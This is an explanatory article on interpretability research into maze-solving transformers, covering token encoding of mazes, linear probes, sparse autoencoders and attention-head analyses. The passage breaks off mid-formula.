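# Finding a World Model Inside a Maze-Solving Transformer: Supervised Probes and Unsupervised Exploration

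## Mazes written as text, and two ways to look for a model of them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and gives a probability for each symbol that could come next. Since 2023, a group of researchers associated with the Colorado School of Mines and Imperial College London has trained small transformers solely to solve mazes described in text, then searched the trained networks for an internal map of the maze. Such a map is usually called a world model, meaning an internal representation that preserves the structure of the task's environment and that the network uses to produce its output.

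Mazes suit this search because the researcher knows the true state of the "world" exactly. Nobody can write down everything that a large language model's training text describes, but a short list of yes-or-no facts describes a maze completely. A researcher can check any candidate map against each one.

### A maze as a string of tokens

The mazes come from maze-dataset, a Python library that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues built for this kind of research and describe in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023). Each maze is a grid of cells. Adjacent cells are either joined by an open passage, called a connection, or separated by a wall. The main generation method, randomised depth-first search, carves passages from cell to unvisited cell, backing up when no unvisited neighbour remains, until it has reached every cell. These mazes have no loops, so exactly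 one route joins any two cells. Other settings forbid forks, which leaves plain corridors, or open extra passages at random, which creates loops. The library then picks two cells at random as origin and target and computes the shortest path between them.

An *n* × *n* grid has 2*n*(*n* − 1) pairs of adjacent cells, and a loop-free maze that reaches every cell opens exactly *n*² − 1 of them. For a 3×3 grid that means 8 connections out of 12 possible. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *maze-dataset*, illustrate the library's storage format with a maze of this size. Here it is with each cell labelled (row, column) and each connection drawn as a line:

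```
(0,0)---(0,1)   (0,2)
  |       |       |
(1,0)   (1,1)---(1,2)
                  |
(2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)
```

The four walls are between (0,1) and (0,2), between (1,0) and (1,1), between (1,0) and (2,0), and between (1,1) and (2,1). If the origin is (1,0) and the target is (2,0), the two cells are adjacent, but because of the wall between them, the shortest path takes seven steps through almost the whole maze. Without that wall, it would take one step.

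Written as text, the maze and its solution look like this:

```
connections   (1,2) ↔ (2,2) ; (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ; (2,1) ↔ (2,0) ;
              (1,1) ↔ (1,2) ; (0,0) ↔ (1,0) ; (2,2) ↔ (2,1) ;
              (0,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (1,1) ↔ (0,1) ;
origin        (1,0)
target        (2,0)
path          (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0)
```

Every cell, arrow and semicolon is one token, the unit of text that the network processes. The row labels on the left stand for special marker tokens that open and close each of the four parts. Each connection takes four tokens (cell, arrow, cell, semicolon), so the eight connections take 32, and the whole sequence, including markers, has 50. If the opening marker is at position 0, the semicolons are at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on, up to 32, and the two cells in each connection are one and three positions before its semicolon.

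The string leaves out some things that a person sees at once in the drawing. It has no token for a wall, so a wall is indicated only by the absence of a pair of neighbouring cells from the list. Each cell is an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the symbol for (1,0) marks it as a neighbour of (2,0), so the network has to learn the layout of the grid from many training examples. The library also shuffles the connections, and either cell of a pair may come first. The three cells that open onto (1,2) appear in the first, fourth and seventh entries of the list above, but a different shuffle would put them elsewhere.

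The 2025 version of the library offers many alternatives to this format, with 19 settings that combine into more than 5.8 million ways to turn a maze into text. One alternative represents each cell with a row token and a column token. The networks discussed here all used one token per cell, which makes their internals easier to study but may also affect what researchers find.

### How a transformer processes the string

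The training method is next-token prediction, the same one that produces the base version of a chatbot. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain it, the network computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible token given all the tokens before it, and training adjusts the network's weights bit by bit to reduce its prediction error. In a maze sequence the order of the connections is random and hence largely unpredictable, whereas the path of a loop-free maze follows entirely from what precedes it. To test a trained network, researchers give it everything up to the marker that opens the path, take the most probable next token, append it, and repeat until the network produces the marker that closes the path. They impose no rules on the output. In the example, a network that had learned the grid but ignored the connections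 could step straight down from (1,0) to (2,0), through the wall.

Each token starts as a vector called its embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the running total for each token is called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the residual stream to a computer memory in which different components store and fetch information in different parts of the vector space. In each layer, attention heads add information copied from earlier token positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position's vector separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the network converts the current position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

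An attention head's contribution has a simple form. If **x**ⱼ is the vector that the head reads at position *j*, the head adds to position *i* the sum

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W **x**ⱼ, taken over all positions *j* up to *i*.

The weights aᵢⱼ are positive, add up to one, and change with the input. They set how much the head draws on each position. The matrix W is fixed after training and determines what the head copies. Suppose that at position 20, the semicolon after "(0,0) ↔ (1,0)", a head puts half its weight on position 17 and half on position 19. It then writes a blend of the two cells' vectors into the semicolon's residual stream, where later layers could read the whole connection from a single position.

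The most common proposal for how a vector can hold a fact is that the fact corresponds to a direction, a fixed vector **d** in the residual stream. If **d** represents the connection between (0,0) and (1,0), its dot product with the residual stream vector **x** should be large when the connection is open and small when it is a wall. If this is right, a researcher can read the fact with a weighted sum and a threshold, and can change it by adding a multiple of **d** to **x** or subtracting one. Millière and Buckner call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. They caution that even where a weighted sum recovers a fact, the network may also hold and use information in non-linear forms.

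### The four networks

The networks come from two studies by overlapping teams. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on two networks named hallway and jirpy. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examines two larger ones, Stan and Terry.

| Network | Study | Parameters | Layers | Width of residual stream | Set apart by | Mazes solved |
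|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallway | 2023 | about 1.2 million | 6 | 128 | training on mazes without forks | 38.3% (6×6, no forks) |
| jirpy | 2023 | about 9.6 million | 12 | 256 | training on branching mazes of varying size | 82.4% (6×6, branching) |
| Stan | 2024 | 19.2 million | 6 | 512 | learned position embeddings, 8 heads per layer | 96.6% |
| Terry | 2024 | 19.0 million | 6 | 512 | rotary position embeddings, 4 heads per layer | 94.3% |

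An appendix table in the 2023 paper swaps the parameter counts for hallway and jirpy. The main text is correct, since a transformer of this design has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, which comes to 1.2 million for hallway and 9.4 million for jirpy.

The last column gives only a rough ranking of the networks. For hallway and jirpy, it counts paths that exactly match the shortest one on held-out mazes of the kind named, and the two studies used different test sets. Hallway was trained on its prediction errors for every token in the sequence, including the shuffled connection list. Jirpy was trained only on its errors in the path, so its training did not directly reward predicting connections. If jirpy nonetheless holds a map of the connections, it learned that map through being trained to output correct paths.

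Stan and Terry were the best performers in a large sweep, one for each way of giving a transformer a token's position in the sequence. Stan has a trained vector for each of 512 positions and adds it to the token's embedding. Terry instead uses a rotary scheme, which builds the distance between two tokens into the calculation of the attention weights. Stan's position vectors, each 512 numbers long, account for the entire difference in size between the two networks, 262,144 parameters. They also matter because they put information about position into the residual stream, alongside whatever Stan stores about the maze.

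Both networks were trained on 5×5 mazes that reached every cell and on sparser 6×6 mazes, all placed within a 7×7 grid. Training therefore included every cell token in the larger grid, but no connection list as long as those of the full 7×7 mazes used in later tests. A full 7×7 maze has 48 connections, compared with 24 in a full 5×5 maze.

### What would count as a world model

The term "world model" has been used loosely, and its definition became stricter over the course of the maze studies. The workshop version of the 2023 study, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, describes world models as breaking a task down into "re-usable perceptual primitives and task-relevant relations". This description doesn't address whether the network uses them. Spies and colleagues later adopted a more demanding definition from the 2024 paper by Millière and Buckner, in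 which a world model is a structure-preserving and causally efficacious representation of the environment.

Each half of the definition can fail separately. For the 3×3 maze, preserving structure would mean that the network's internal state differs systematically between an open passage and a wall for each of the 12 pairs of adjacent cells. Spies and colleagues require this only as far as the task does, so the network need not store anything irrelevant to the path. Causal efficacy concerns how the internal state affects the output. Suppose a researcher edits the internal state during a run so that it represents a connection between (1,0) and (2,0), but leaves the text unchanged. This kind of edit is called an intervention. If the network uses the map, its path should shrink from seven steps to one. If it still outputs the seven-step detour, either the edit missed the representation or the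 network was not relying on it, and these two explanations turn out to be hard to tell apart.

This definition is fairly easy to meet, because a network could do so with a static map, without trying out routes in advance or simulating moves. Millière and Buckner (2026) keep almost the same wording but ask whether a world model should also be globally coherent and support planning. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds tests to exclude maps that were already readily available in the input.

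### Two routes to finding one

Spies and colleagues distinguish two broad ways to look for a world model. One is to assume what form the model takes and check whether the network contains it, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained with labels to predict a chosen fact from the network's activations. The researcher decides beforehand which facts to look for and at which token, and with a linear probe also assumes that a weighted sum of the activations should be enough to read them. The 2023 study mainly used this approach, training linear probes to recover every wall in the maze from the single vector at the marker that opens the path.

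The other approach is to examine the network's internals first, then judge whether any structure found there amounts to a map. A researcher can inspect attention patterns to see which positions each head draws on, or train a sparse autoencoder and examine what each of its units responds to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the activations from a few active units out of a large set. With this approach, the researcher does not have to assume in advance that the network stores connections, or that it stores each of them along one direction.

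Spies and colleagues used both routes in their 2024 paper. They first noticed attention heads in the earliest layer that gather information about a connection's two cells at the semicolon after it, and they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream following that layer. The autoencoders' units come without labels, so to find which units corresponded to which connection, they trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on examples labelled as having or lacking each connection. The first route assumes a list of possible connections at the start, but here they used the list after training the autoencoders, to interpret the features.

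## The case for assuming a form and testing it with probes

The main advantage of the supervised approach is that it tests a claim that could easily be false. For the maze networks, the claim is that linear probes can read every possible wall from the activations at one chosen token. A network might solve mazes without storing the walls at all, or it might store them at other tokens or in a form that no weighted sum can read. In any of these cases, the probes would score badly.

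Li and colleagues, in their 2025 definition of a world model, put claims of this kind into symbols. Let *w* be a maze, α the procedure that writes it out as text, f₁ the network's computation up to the layer under study, and φ the function that lists the maze's walls. The network holds a model of the walls at that layer if some function *g* satisfies

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every maze, or in practice for nearly every one. Here *g* is the probe. If *g* could be any function at all, the definition would be empty, because an elaborate enough *g* could work out the walls by itself from whatever trace of the text survived in the activations. Li and colleagues therefore require *g* to come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand, most commonly the linear ones.

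### A thermometer at every layer

Linear probes predate the debate about world models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks, and suggested thinking of the classifiers as thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. They trained the probes separately from the network, so probing did not alter it. Fitting a linear classifier in the usual way is also a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Probes with hidden layers lack this guarantee. If two linear probes are trained on the same data but score differently, the difference very probably comes from the activations.

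In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers, with almost no increases along the way. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before, so later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones. The error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. Likewise, the prompt to a maze network already determines every wall, and a probe measures how far the network has gathered those facts in one place and separated them from one another.

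### From Othello boards to maze walls

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used probes to look for a world model in a network that played the board game Othello. They trained an eight-layer transformer on game transcripts, which list the squares where players placed discs. A transcript never shows the board, and a move can flip discs several squares away, so finding a disc's colour generally means working through the earlier moves. The researchers trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, compared with more than 25% on an untrained one.

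The network seemed to store the board in a non-linear form. Then Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. This is encouraging for anyone who favours stating a form in advance, because both hypotheses were explicit enough to test. The original failed by a clear margin, and the new one passed. The maze researchers adopted the linear version of the method.

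### Reading a whole maze from one vector

Ivanitskiy and colleagues chose to read the model's activations at the marker that opens the path. It is the last token of the prompt, so attention heads can bring in information from the entire connection list, the origin and the target. The marker is the same in every maze, so if its residual stream vector differs between two mazes whose prompts have the same length, the difference must come from other tokens.

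They ran the network on many mazes and recorded this vector at every layer. For each layer *l*, each cell (*x*, *y*) and each of the four directions *d*, they then trained a separate probe **p**, which is simply a vector of the same length as the residual stream. Writing **R**ₗ for the recorded vector, the rule is:

predict a wall on side *d* of cell (*x*, *y*) if **R**ₗ · **p**ₗ(*x*, *y*, *d*) > 0.5, and an opening otherwise.

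If a wall counts as 1 and an opening as 0, the threshold lies halfway between them.

The 3×3 maze from the previous section would need 9 × 4 = 36 probes per layer. It has a wall between (1,0) and (2,0), so the probes for the lower side of (1,0) and the upper side of (2,0) should both output numbers above 0.5. The cells (0,0) and (1,0) are joined, so the probe for the upper side of (1,0) should output a number below 0.5. Together, the 36 predictions describe the whole maze, with each interior boundary predicted twice, once from each side. A 6×6 maze needs 144 probes per layer, or 1,728 for all twelve of jirpy's layers.

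All the probes for a given layer read the same vector, which has 256 entries in jirpy. A 6×6 maze has 60 pairs of adjacent cells, so each pair could in principle have its own direction. It was an open question whether the network would represent the pairs this way.

Over 15,000 mazes, jirpy's probes were most accurate at layer 2, averaging more than 90%, and accuracy declined in later layers. The researchers could redraw whole mazes from the single vector, with some walls missing and some added. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues show several of these reconstructions in a poster on the same work, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, and say they did not select them for quality.

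Average probe accuracy somewhat overstates how well the maze is reconstructed. The outer boundary of a maze is always a wall, so 24 of the 144 probes for a 6×6 maze can be right every time without using any information from the token. At exactly 90% accuracy, about 14 of the 144 predictions would still be wrong, and a single wrong wall can change the route. Still, the probes recovered most of the maze from a token that only marks the start of the path.

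Probe accuracy peaks early here, whereas Alain and Bengio found that it rose steadily with depth, probably because their probes predicted the same label that the network had to output. A maze network has to output the next cell and uses the walls only as an intermediate step. Probes should therefore decode the walls most accurately at some intermediate layer, and less accurately in later layers as the network works on the path.

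Ivanitskiy and colleagues found some support for this with a different readout called the Tuned Lens. It fits a linear map for each layer that translates the layer's vectors into the final layer's format, which shows roughly what the network would predict if it stopped at that layer. They applied it to the cells in 50 generated paths and compared the probability of adjacent cells not blocked by a wall with the probability of all adjacent cells. The unblocked cells became relatively more probable after layer 2, about where the walls had become easiest to read.

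### One readout for many networks

Neurons in two separately trained networks can play quite different roles, so comparing the networks neuron by neuron makes little sense. A researcher can instead probe both networks for the same list of walls and compare the scores. For people who favour this approach, that is perhaps its most practical advantage.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues used probes on a sweep of networks with different sizes and training times. Four in five of the networks that solved mazes well and had probe accuracies above 90% were easiest to decode at layer 2, and the rest at layer 3. Networks that performed poorly often reached their highest probe accuracy in later layers, and their probe accuracy never exceeded 80%. Jirpy had both the best maze-solving accuracy and the best probe accuracy in the sweep.

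Hallway, the network trained on mazes without forks, developed no clear linear representation of the maze. On the poster, the researchers suggest that a network doesn't need a world model if it only has to follow a path. This is plausible, because the only real decision in a maze without forks is which way to leave the origin. After that, the network can look up one connection at a time. But hallway is also much smaller than jirpy, and its training covered the connection list as well as the path, so comparing these two networks can't show which difference mattered.

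The researchers also trained new probes on checkpoints, copies of each network saved at intervals during training. In jirpy, maze-solving improved most sharply when the decodability of the maze was rising fastest. They compare this to grokking, an abrupt improvement on unseen examples that other researchers have linked to structured representations forming. They call the result "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the network uses the map. This caution seems right, since another change at the same time could have produced both improvements.

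*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) makes a stronger case for using probes as a common measure. It examines transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. Its main readout, which is closely related to a linear probe, averages the activations recorded at each intersection, then assigns a new activation to the intersection with the nearest average. This still requires labels and an assumed list of facts, but no trained classifier. An intersection counts as decoded if the readout identifies it correctly at least 90% of the time on new rides.

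The readout decoded 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in two networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. When the researchers repeatedly forced these networks off their route, they reached the destination in 0.0% and 0.2% of rides. In three networks trained on random walks, the readout decoded 99.6% to 99.9% of intersections, and the networks arrived in 63.1% to 78.5% of rides. The readout therefore clearly separates the weak navigators from the competent ones, but it is little help in ranking the competent ones because their scores are nearly identical even though their success rates differ.

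Beckmann and colleagues also trained a network of their own on random walks and applied several readouts as it learned:

| Training step | Intersections decoded | Exact set of legal turns recovered | Test rides with no illegal turn | Arrivals despite forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 3.8% | 38.6% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| 1,500 | 8.8% | 86.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 71.1% | 99.4% | 48.5% | 29.0% |
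| 45,000 | 97.6% | 99.4% | 87.0% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 77.0% |

By step 1,500, the network's representation of an intersection usually indicated which turns were legal there, but the readout could reliably distinguish very few intersections from one another. Beckmann and colleagues infer that the network first learned to group intersections by their legal turns, then to distinguish intersections within each group. Navigation improved mostly in the second phase. The maze study had only one curve for the whole map, so it could not have revealed such an order.

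The researchers tested for knowledge of the streets in two ways, with conflicting results. Between steps 30,000 and 300,000, the accuracy of a linear probe for the next intersection rose from 72.4% to 82.6%, while the score on an insertion test fell from 59.3% to 32.2%. The insertion test supplied one intersection's representation and checked whether the right successor became active. The researchers came to prefer the probe, partly because they would expect the score to rise while the network was still improving. That reasoning is a little circular, but they also suggest that the insertion test might become less suitable during training because it supplies only one past position, whereas the network normally draws on several.

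Probing several layers at several training steps can show that further training makes a fact harder to read in one part of the network. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), linear probes predict the current subgoal of an agent in a grid world from the activations of a six-layer transformer. Their accuracy jumps from about 30% to about 50% near the middle of the network. Close to the output, accuracy gets worse if the transformer has trained for more than 100,000 steps.

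### What a failed probe rules out

In the sweep of maze networks, some networks solved mazes well even though the probes could not read a maze from them, which complicates the method. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write on the poster that not all transformers form linear world models, "but the best ones do". The experiment doesn't quite establish that some transformers don't form one.

A low score means that at least one of three assumptions is wrong: that the network represents the walls, that it does so at the marker that opens the path, or that a weighted sum can read each wall there. We can't tell which from the score alone. The assumption about location is the easiest to doubt. In Stan and Terry, Spies and colleagues found information about each connection at the semicolon that follows it. A network could leave the information there and use attention to fetch the relevant connection each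 time it picks the next cell. It would never need to assemble a complete map at the start of the path, so probes at that token would score badly even though the network had a usable map spread across the semicolons.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues probed every layer but only at one token, so their negative results apply only to that token. To conclude that a network has no map of the walls, they would also have to probe the semicolons and the path cells, and probably try non-linear probes. Each further failure would make the absence of a map more likely without proving it.

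Even when a probe scores highly, the network might not use the information it reads. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) used probes on the internal state of a recurrent maze solver to tell whether its path was valid, with up to 95.7% accuracy. Yet deleting the directions the probes found affected the solver's behaviour about as much as deleting random ones. The maze-transformer researchers also had trouble steering with their probes.

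### A language model in a text grid world

The networks discussed so far each learned one narrow task from scratch. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained a whole square grid written as text, with one token per cell. The model was asked to move an agent to a goal one step at a time, and it wrote out some reasoning before each move. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15, and from completely open to maze-like.

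The researchers recorded activations at three of the model's layers, at the formatting tokens just before and just after the reasoning. They trained one probe for all positions, whereas the maze study used a separate probe for each wall. The probe took an activation vector **r** and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted that cell's type: agent, goal, wall, open, or padding for positions outside the smaller grids. They ran it on all the coordinates to produce what they call a cognitive map.

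On 11×11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of cells correctly and a two-layer probe 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The design of the linear probe makes this hard to conclude. For a cell type *c*, such a probe computes a score of the form

s_c(x, y) = **u**_c · **r** + a_c x + b_c y + k_c,

where **u**_c, a_c, b_c and k_c are fixed after training. The activation enters only through the first term, which is the same for every cell in the grid. It can raise the score for "wall" everywhere at once, but it can't raise it for one cell and lower it for the next. A linear probe of this kind would do badly even if the model stored each cell's type along a direction of its own, which is exactly the arrangement that the maze probes could detect. The two-layer probe can combine the activation with the coordinates, so it doesn't have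 this handicap. A fair test of linear encoding would need a separate linear probe for each cell.

The two-layer probe recovered a blurry map. It found the goal cell in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, and the agent's cell in 72% to 100%, but it also gave those labels to several nearby cells. Training may have encouraged this, because the researchers repeated examples of the rarer cell types until they were as common as the most frequent one. The probe recovered walls less well. When the researchers kept only the most likely position for the agent and for the goal, the average error stayed below two steps even on 15×15 grids. The map was most accurate at the middle of the three layers, although information about the goal was already present at the earliest.

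After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, but the two-layer probe's error in estimating the distance to the goal also fell, from 3.16 steps to 2.67. A small decoder trained to predict the next ten actions got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. Before reasoning, it got the first five all correct in 7.3% of cases, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. For sequences of five or more actions, it did better with activations from before the reasoning than with those from after.

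Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's representations, away from the layout of the grid and towards the next move. Part of the change may have a simpler explanation. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually chosen a move and often stated it, so the tokens that follow could copy that decision from the text. The model can also still attend to the grid in the prompt, just as a maze network can attend to the semicolons, so a drop in accuracy at the formatting tokens doesn't mean that the model can no longer use the grid's layout.

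The researchers then examined the model's mistakes by comparing its actions with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its actions were optimal on the decoded map. Of the actions that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that some of the errors came from representing the grid incorrectly rather than from failing to pursue the goal. But the actions generally fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. For 11×11 grids, 84.1% were optimal on the real grid and 77.3% on the decoded one. The probe evidently missed some of the information behind the model's choices. Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but also made it easier for any action to count as optimal.

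A final experiment replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position, to test whether the model's move would change. Replacing activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, which included attempts at the formatting tokens from which the probes had decoded the map. Replacing them at all layers at once changed the move, but only at the grid tokens or at the token immediately before the answer.

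## The case for exploring without a fixed form

A probe can test whether a maze network or a language model contains an encoding that somebody has thought of, but it can't find a new one.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a general version of this argument in defence of sparse autoencoders. They separate tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. Detecting mentions of dogs in a text starts from a known concept, and they concede that simpler methods tend to do this better. But a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline is looking for a concept they can't yet name, so they have no labels to train a classifier on. An unsupervised method can give them a long list of candidates.

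"Unknown" here may describe a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher didn't know was the relevant one. Similarly, researchers know what a connection in a maze is, but not where the network stores it or in how many pieces.

Sometimes the encoding is a surprise. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to predict shortest paths on graphs, and two layers were enough for graphs of up to 10 nodes. The networks had learned an embedding that correlated with the spectral decomposition of the line graph. In a line graph, each node represents an edge of the original graph, and two nodes are linked if their edges share an endpoint. The line graph of a maze would have one node per connection, with (0,0)–(0,1) linked to (0,0)–(1,0) because both touch (0,0). A spectral decomposition describes the graph through the eigenvectors of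 a matrix built from its links, which can serve as coordinates for the nodes.

A researcher probably wouldn't put this near the top of a list of things to probe for. Cohen and colleagues also used it to derive a new approximate path-finding algorithm, which greedily picks each next node in the space of these coordinates.

### Distances between cell embeddings

The 2023 maze study relied mostly on probes, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues also did some exploring, starting with the token embeddings. After training, cells close together on the grid tended to have embeddings close together. The researchers measured both distances by adding up the absolute differences between coordinates. The correlation appeared in both hallway and jirpy, but only at short distances.

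These embeddings reflect distance on the grid but can't reflect the length of a route, because a cell has the same embedding in every maze. In the 3×3 example, (1,0) and (2,0) are one step apart on the grid but seven steps apart through the maze. The embeddings supply the layout that the text leaves out, and the network has to get which cells connect from the prompt.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that closeness in the text can't explain the pattern by itself, because the library shuffles the connection list. This holds for separate entries, but the two cells within an entry are always neighbours, and so are consecutive cells in a path. The training text so has plenty of direct evidence about which cells are adjacent and much less about cells further apart, which may be why the correlation fades with distance.

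Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. The directions for intersections that are close on the map tend to be aligned, though the tendency is stronger for intersections with the same legal moves. Those directions depend on labels, whereas the distances in the maze networks can be computed directly from the embedding weights.

### A head that follows corridors

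A second exploratory find came from hallway, the small network trained on mazes without forks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads helped it to choose the right next token. They used direct logit attribution, which measures how far a head's output points towards the correct token. For head *h* in layer *l*, the score is the average over many examples of

LayerNorm(**R**ₗ,ₕ) · (E(c) − r(c)),

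where **R**ₗ,ₕ is the head's output, E(c) is the embedding of the correct token, and r(c) is the average embedding of all the other tokens. LayerNorm is a rescaling step. The researchers calculated the score separately for several kinds of prediction, such as the first step away from the origin, a random later step, and the marker that ends the path.

The researchers then looked at which tokens the high-scoring heads attended to. One head in the last layer attended to recent occurrences of the current cell. A head in the second layer attended to the marker that closes the target section, and the researchers guess that a later head uses this to find the target, which is the token just before the marker. The most interesting head, also in the last layer, was one they called an adjacency head. It put most of its attention on cells exactly one open step from the current position, so its attention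 followed the passages of the maze in the prompt.

In a sample of 200 examples, some of its attention went to cells further away by route, but always an odd number of steps away. These cells were grid neighbours on the other side of a wall. The distance is odd because, if you colour the grid like a chessboard, neighbouring cells have opposite colours and every step changes the colour, so any route between neighbours takes an odd number of steps.

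The probes found no clear linear map in hallway, but they were applied only at the marker that opens the path, and their results alone did not reveal the adjacency head. That head acts later, while the network is producing the path, and would suit a network that looks up one connection at a time.

But the evidence that hallway depends on this head is weak. Attribution scores and attention patterns are correlational, and the researchers left for future work the obvious test of disabling the head to see whether performance drops. The workshop version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, calls its evidence preliminary. A later maze paper, *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), includes adjacency heads in a summary of what interpretability work "demonstrates", but that word is too strong. Even with this head, hallway doesn't reliably stay inside the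 corridors. Only 54.3% of its paths through 6×6 mazes without forks avoided crossing walls.

### Activations that branch like the maze

The maze networks learn the layout of one fixed grid during training. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) studied a transformer that has to learn the layout of each new maze from the prompt. The prompt contains a record of an agent wandering through the maze, and each entry lists a state, the action taken there, the next state, and any reward. The transformer then receives a query state and has to output the best action from there. Its weights don't change between mazes, so this is called in-context reinforcement learning.

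The researchers represented each state as a vector of ten numbers, which they generated afresh for every maze, so the states had no fixed names. They used two kinds of environment, a 5×5 open grid and a maze shaped like a binary tree, where each junction leads to two branches. The test trees had seven levels and 127 states, with the reward at the end of one branch.

To see how the transformer represented a tree-shaped maze, the researchers took its activations at the query token for every state and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. After a single entry of experience, the activations plotted along the top two directions showed no spatial structure. With a long record, the points split into branches that roughly resembled the maze. On the open grid, they spread out into something like a grid, although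 the training objective required neither arrangement.

Fang and Rajan also tried to measure the resemblance with a score defined in advance. The score assigns two states that are D actions apart a similarity of γᴰ, with γ between 0 and 1, then checks whether the activations have the same pattern of similarities. Tree mazes scored lower than open grids, even with the best-fitting γ for each. In trees, the score also changed substantially when the researchers removed all information about rewards, although the plots still showed the branches. They concluded that the score probably fits this coarse branching badly and that other measures might work better. Here, a fixed idea of what a map should look like led them to underrate structure that was visible in an unlabelled plot.

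Some of that structure came from the input, though, because the researchers had given nearby states similar vectors. When they trained a version with unrelated vectors, the first layer still roughly separated the two main branches, but the branching was less clear.

They then worked out how the transformer chooses an action in a tree, which it does without a map in the usual sense. The best move is deeper into the tree in only six of the 127 states, those on the route from the root to the reward. In almost all the others, it is back towards the root. The transformer seems to exploit this by moving back towards the root by default. It tags the entries in its record that lie on the route to the reward, and does something different only if a tagged entry contains the current state.

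To support this account, Fang and Rajan trained linear decoders, which recovered the tag from the entries with high accuracy. They also restricted what the query token could attend to in the last layer. Limiting it to entries containing the current state did not affect its output, but also excluding entries on the route made the output worse. They used labels only after exploration had suggested what to label. Testing for a complete map of the 127 states would have revealed little about how the transformer makes decisions.

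Plots alone are much weaker evidence. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) examines a network that predicts what an agent will see next in a maze. The paper plots the network's memory states from 12 walks through four mazes using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. It takes the plot as evidence that the network implicitly learns a spatial map. But memory states from the same maze could lie close together just because the agent saw the same surroundings on each walk, whether or not the network had stored their layout. It would take a further test to tell whether it had.

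### Heads that gather each connection at its semicolon

Spies and colleagues also began by looking at attention in the first layers of Stan and Terry. At the semicolons in the connection list, three of Stan's eight first-layer heads (heads 3, 5 and 7) and all four of Terry's consistently put nearly all their attention on the token one position back or the token three positions back. Those two tokens are the cells of the connection that the semicolon ends.

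The researchers examined the heads' weights to find out what the heads were copying. McCormick (2025) explains that a head consists of two independent processes. One sets the attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions. The other applies the fixed matrix W from the earlier formula, usually called the output-value matrix, W_OV.

In the first layer, the heads read vectors that have barely changed from the embeddings. Spies and colleagues could therefore find what a head would write for each cell by multiplying the cell's embedding by W_OV, without running the network on a maze. When they plotted the lengths of these vectors on the grid, Stan's heads showed a chessboard pattern. Head 3 wrote long vectors for even cells, those whose row and column numbers have an even sum. Heads 5 and 7 mostly wrote long vectors for odd cells.

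The attention weights had the same pattern. The semicolon's query vector best matched the key vectors of even cells in head 3 and those of odd cells in head 7. Head 5 tended to split its attention between the two cells but sometimes did what head 7 usually did. Stan's position vectors probably account for the other part of the pattern, the tendency to attend to tokens one and three positions back.

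This is an efficient division of labour, because a connection always joins an even cell to an odd one. Take the semicolon at position 20 in the 3×3 example, after "(0,0) ↔ (1,0)". Head 3 should attend three positions back to (0,0), and head 7 one position back to (1,0). Between them, they add

W_OV³ **t**(0,0) + W_OV⁷ **t**(1,0)

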